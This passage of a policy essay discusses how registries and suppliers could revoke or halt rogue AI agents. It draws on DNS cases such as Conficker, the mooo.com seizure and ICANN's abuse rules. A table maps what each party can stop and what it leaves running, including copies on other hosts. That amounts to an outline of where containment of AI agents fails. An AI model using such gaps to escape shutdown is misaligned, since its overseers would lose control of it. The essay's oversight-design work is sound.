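The registry can also warn relying parties directly. A bank that followed the registry's feed could refuse the agent within seconds, but a shop that didn't follow it wouldn't get the warning. Williams describes how internet providers and companies can run resolvers that check each name's reputation and block bad ones in real time, which works even for programs whose developers have made no preparations. He also describes a system that lets devices inside an organisation connect only to destinations that a trusted resolver has looked up. This could stop much of an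 agent's outward traffic, but whoever runs the agent's network would control it.

### Conficker and the limits of blocking names

In late 2008 a worm called Conficker, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began to infect millions of Windows machines. Each infected machine checked a list of domain names every day for instructions from the worm's author. Security researchers worked out the lists in advance, and registry operators blocked the names before the author could register them.

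The first versions of the Conficker worm used 250 domain names a day. A version released in February 2009 was set to use 50,000 a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, so ICANN's staff had to ask registries around the world for help. Piscitello (2010) reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some country registries wouldn't block names without a court order. Waiting even a day for an order could hinder the response, because the lists of names changed daily.

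The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 participants. The working group saw keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines as its biggest success, although the author had updated nearly a million of them to the February version. It saw its inability to clean the machines as its biggest failure. About seven million were still infected in October 2009, according to an estimate Piscitello cites. Microsoft had released a fix weeks before the worm appeared but couldn't make every owner install it.

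Blocking names would probably achieve less against a rogue AI agent than it did against the Conficker worm. Conficker was mostly idle on machines that couldn't reach its author for instructions. An AI agent already has a goal and uses a language model to choose each next step, so it can continue without new instructions. If a company controls its agent through the agent's domain, suspending that domain could even block the company's own instruction to stop.

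### The mooo.com seizure

On 11 February 2011, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carried out warrants against ten domain names that it linked to child pornography. ICE also took mooo.com, which belonged to a free service that let people create their own names under that domain. WJLTA's *Department of Homeland Security Mistakenly Shuts Down 84,000 Web Sites* (2011) explains that all the affected sites used names under mooo.com. Their visitors saw a government banner about the penalties for child pornography.

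Service came back within two days, but HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites* reported that the banners took another three days to disappear completely. ICE later said it had inadvertently seized a higher-level domain.

A platform that hosts agents for thousands of small businesses could easily be in the same position as mooo.com. If it names all the agents under one domain, as most DNS-based designs allow, suspending that domain to stop one agent would take down the rest. A registry with a separate entry for each agent could avoid this by revoking only the rogue agent's entry.

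### ICANN's rules on abuse

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registry operators to act against domains used for phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to false sites) or spam that delivers any of these. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* explains that a registrar with good evidence must act "promptly", but sets no deadline. A registry operator can act on the domain directly or refer it to the registrar with the evidence.

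ICANN gives two examples of how to weigh collateral damage. In one, a five-day-old domain shows nothing but a false bank login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, a false page is on a franchisee's part of a car dealership's domain. The dealership has used the domain for three years and depends on it for email, so the registrar leaves it running and asks the dealership to remove the page, which takes up to three business days.

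A payment agent that sends money to the wrong suppliers may not fit any of ICANN's categories. The company could report a suspected crime, and the DNS Research Federation notes that registrars must review well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours. But an agent can do a lot of damage through error or misjudgement without anyone committing a crime.

ICANN (2026) reported opening 463 investigations under the new rules by 5 December 2025 and issuing four formal breach notices. According to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, there had been nearly 530 investigations by April 2026, which had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains.

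Registrars handle far more cases themselves. NiceNIC (2026), a single registrar, recorded 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains in April. It paused 8,160 of the domains and took two days on average to respond. These are the company's own figures, and other registrars may be slower or faster. A rogue payment agent that made one wrong $500 payment every minute would lose $1.44 million in the two days before the registrar responded.

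ICANN's supervision is fairly distant. In 2025 it received 455 abuse complaints about registry operators and, according to its data, closed 427 of them before sending an operator a first inquiry. Many of these complaints may have been unfounded or sent to the wrong place, so the number doesn't prove neglect. ICANN can also end a registrar's accreditation, but its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) attributes the eleven termination notices ICANN sent that April mainly to unpaid fees.

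### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. He also wanted ICANN to help revoke certificates for names in those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. He argued that this would limit Russian propaganda.

Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later. He replied that ICANN had no mandate to impose sanctions or cut off parts of the internet and couldn't revoke the certificates. Independent organisations ran the root servers. He also warned that acting on one country's demand would do lasting damage to trust in the system.

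The refusal left Russian government websites online while Russia was attacking Ukraine. But removing .ru would also have cut off hospitals, shops and critics of the war, and other governments would have cited it as a precedent in their own conflicts. A request to remove one agent is much narrower, so Marby's reasons don't rule it out. His reasons apply more strongly to a request to remove every agent from one country, which an agent registry could easily receive in wartime.

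### Who can halt the agent itself

The company that runs the agent should try to stop it first. If that fails, the agent still needs a model to choose its steps, a computer to run on and services to act through. The suppliers of these can usually do more to stop it than a registry can.

| Party | What it can do | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Registry or registrar | Remove the listing, name or certificate | The program, and its dealings with anyone who doesn't check |
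| Model provider | Block the account that the agent uses to reach the model | Any part of the program that works without the model |
| Computing host | Shut down the machine | Any copies on other hosts |
| Payment firm | Freeze the account or card | Everything that costs nothing, such as copying data or sending messages |
| Service that the agent contacts | Cancel its login or refuse its requests | Its dealings with every other service |

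The computing host comes closest to stopping the agent completely. But it may know only that a customer has rented a machine, and shutting that machine down could also stop unrelated programs. A model provider can stop an agent at its next step, because the agent has to prompt the model again. This doesn't work if the company operating the agent runs the model on its own computers. None of these parties can undo what the agent has already done, such as a payment that has cleared.

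The service under attack often has the best evidence and can act without asking anyone, as WorkOS did when it cut off the agent that was copying its records. Cutting off the agent protects only that service, though. A payment firm can limit the financial damage everywhere the agent uses its account with the firm, but can do little about stolen data.

### One revocation for everyone

These parties usually don't know about each other. The payment firm may not know which model the agent uses, and the model provider may not know where the agent's program runs. A registry could connect them, because the company could name all its suppliers when it registers the agent. The registry would keep the list confidential.

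In an emergency, the registry would check the request and publish a signed notice with the agent's identifier, the reason and an expiry time. The model provider would block the agent's account, the host would pause its machine and the payment firm would stop its transfers. Services the agent might contact would refuse its requests. Each would report back so the registry could follow up with any that had not acted.

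The hard part is making sure that everyone acts on the same agent. A bank knows the payment agent by an account number, and a host knows it as a rented machine. Neither would recognise payments.example.com unless the company had told them the name or the registry's private record included their reference numbers. An out-of-date record could lead the host to shut down the wrong machine.

The reason for a registry's notice matters too. A bank should stop an agent's transfers if the agent is paying people against its company's wishes, but not if the company is just late with a registration fee. ANS already has a signed public feed that could carry such notices, but the April draft doesn't require model providers, hosts or payment firms to follow the feed. They would probably want protection from lawsuits before acting on somebody else's decision.

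Italy has built something similar for illegal live streaming. Raffaele Sommese, a researcher, described the platform at an ICANN (2026) meeting in June. The country's communications regulator oversees it, and internet providers receive blocks through it that should take effect within 30 minutes of detection. The providers had to build their own blocking systems. The platform was at first supposed to handle only 20,000 names and addresses, partly because of the burden on providers. A shared system for revoking agents would similarly need money and staff at every company expected to honour it.

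### Why a stronger registry is more dangerous

As more banks and AI assistants require agents to be registered, removing a rogue agent from the registry becomes more effective, but removing an honest one by mistake does more damage.

Wrongful removals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a registry lists a million agents, of which 100 go rogue in a year, and an automated test flags 99 percent of the rogue agents and 0.1 percent of the others. If the registry removed every flagged agent, it would remove 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever rogue agents are rare. A sensible operator would therefore use automated tests to choose cases for review and limit instant removal to cases with strong evidence.

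An attacker who broke into the registry could revoke legitimate agents, perhaps to extort money from their owners. Under the ANS draft, every log entry records which of the operator's systems produced it, so auditors could trace false revocations afterwards. But the draft makes revocation permanent, so an owner would have to register a new version of the agent and wait for customers to accept it.

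Governments could demand removals for political reasons. SSAC warns that a DNS block may affect users outside the country that ordered it, and that some governments use such blocks for censorship. If banks and assistants everywhere relied on one agent registry, an order from its host government could shut a business out of markets in other countries. The registry could reduce this risk by publishing who ordered each removal and where it applied. Banks and assistants elsewhere could then decide whether to follow it.

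### What a fair removal would involve

Domain holders can't rely on a common appeals process when a registrar makes a mistake about abuse. In 2025 NetBeacon, a group that works on DNS abuse, proposed a way to challenge such mistakes. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, lists this among NetBeacon's five proposals. ICANN's policy council chose to start with two other subjects: checking an abuser's other domains and limiting new customers' access to bulk registration tools. The first working group on these subjects aims to publish an initial report by February 2027.

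An agent registry could write its removal procedure before it has many users, starting with a short public list of grounds. Reasonable grounds include a request from the accountable party, a stolen key, strong evidence of serious harm and a valid court order. A competitor's complaint or a government's dislike of an agent shouldn't be enough.

A request from the accountable party is the easiest case, but the registry still has to verify that the request is genuine. The ANS draft has the agent's host sign revocation requests with its own key, which is a problem if an intruder controls that key or has locked the company out. The company should therefore keep a separate emergency key away from the agent's computer.

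In other cases, the registry should normally send the accountable party its evidence and allow time for a reply. The group fighting the Conficker worm took a similar step when the worm's list happened to include a legitimate domain. It contacted the owner in advance and offered help with the expected traffic from infected machines, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). If nobody is in charge of an agent, the registry could instead publish a notice so that people who depend on the agent can object or find a replacement.

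A registry can't always give notice before suspending an agent, since a rogue payment agent could empty an account while the registry waited for a reply. The registry operator needs the power to suspend an agent immediately, but the suspension should expire after a short period, such as 72 hours, unless an independent reviewer extends it. After the Conficker worm, ICANN created a procedure that lets registries facing a security threat request contract waivers for actions they plan to take or have already taken. The procedure helps registries act quickly but gives no remedy to someone whose name is wrongly blocked.

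Appeals should go to somebody who had no part in the decision and doesn't work for a competitor of the agent's owner. The reviewer needs the power to restore the agent while considering the case. For a business that depends on its agent, an answer within a day could matter more than a long hearing. The registry should publish its reasons for each reversal. NiceNIC restored 350 domains in April, about 4 percent of the number it paused, but this doesn't show its error rate, because some holders may have fixed a real problem and others may have wrongly lost their names and never complained.

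When a registry restores an agent, it has to tell everyone who received the original notice. If the model provider resumes service but the bank misses the message, the agent still can't pay anyone. The registry should send the reversal through the same feed as the notice and ask each recipient to confirm it. Because nobody can delete an entry from a transparency log, the correction should also appear wherever a program looks up the old accusation. The registry should not revoke an agent permanently until the time for an appeal has passed.

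The registry could also agree to compensate businesses that it carelessly removes. This would encourage it to check the evidence, but it might hesitate in a real emergency because of the possible cost. Limiting compensation to removals that broke the registry's own rules would reduce that problem.
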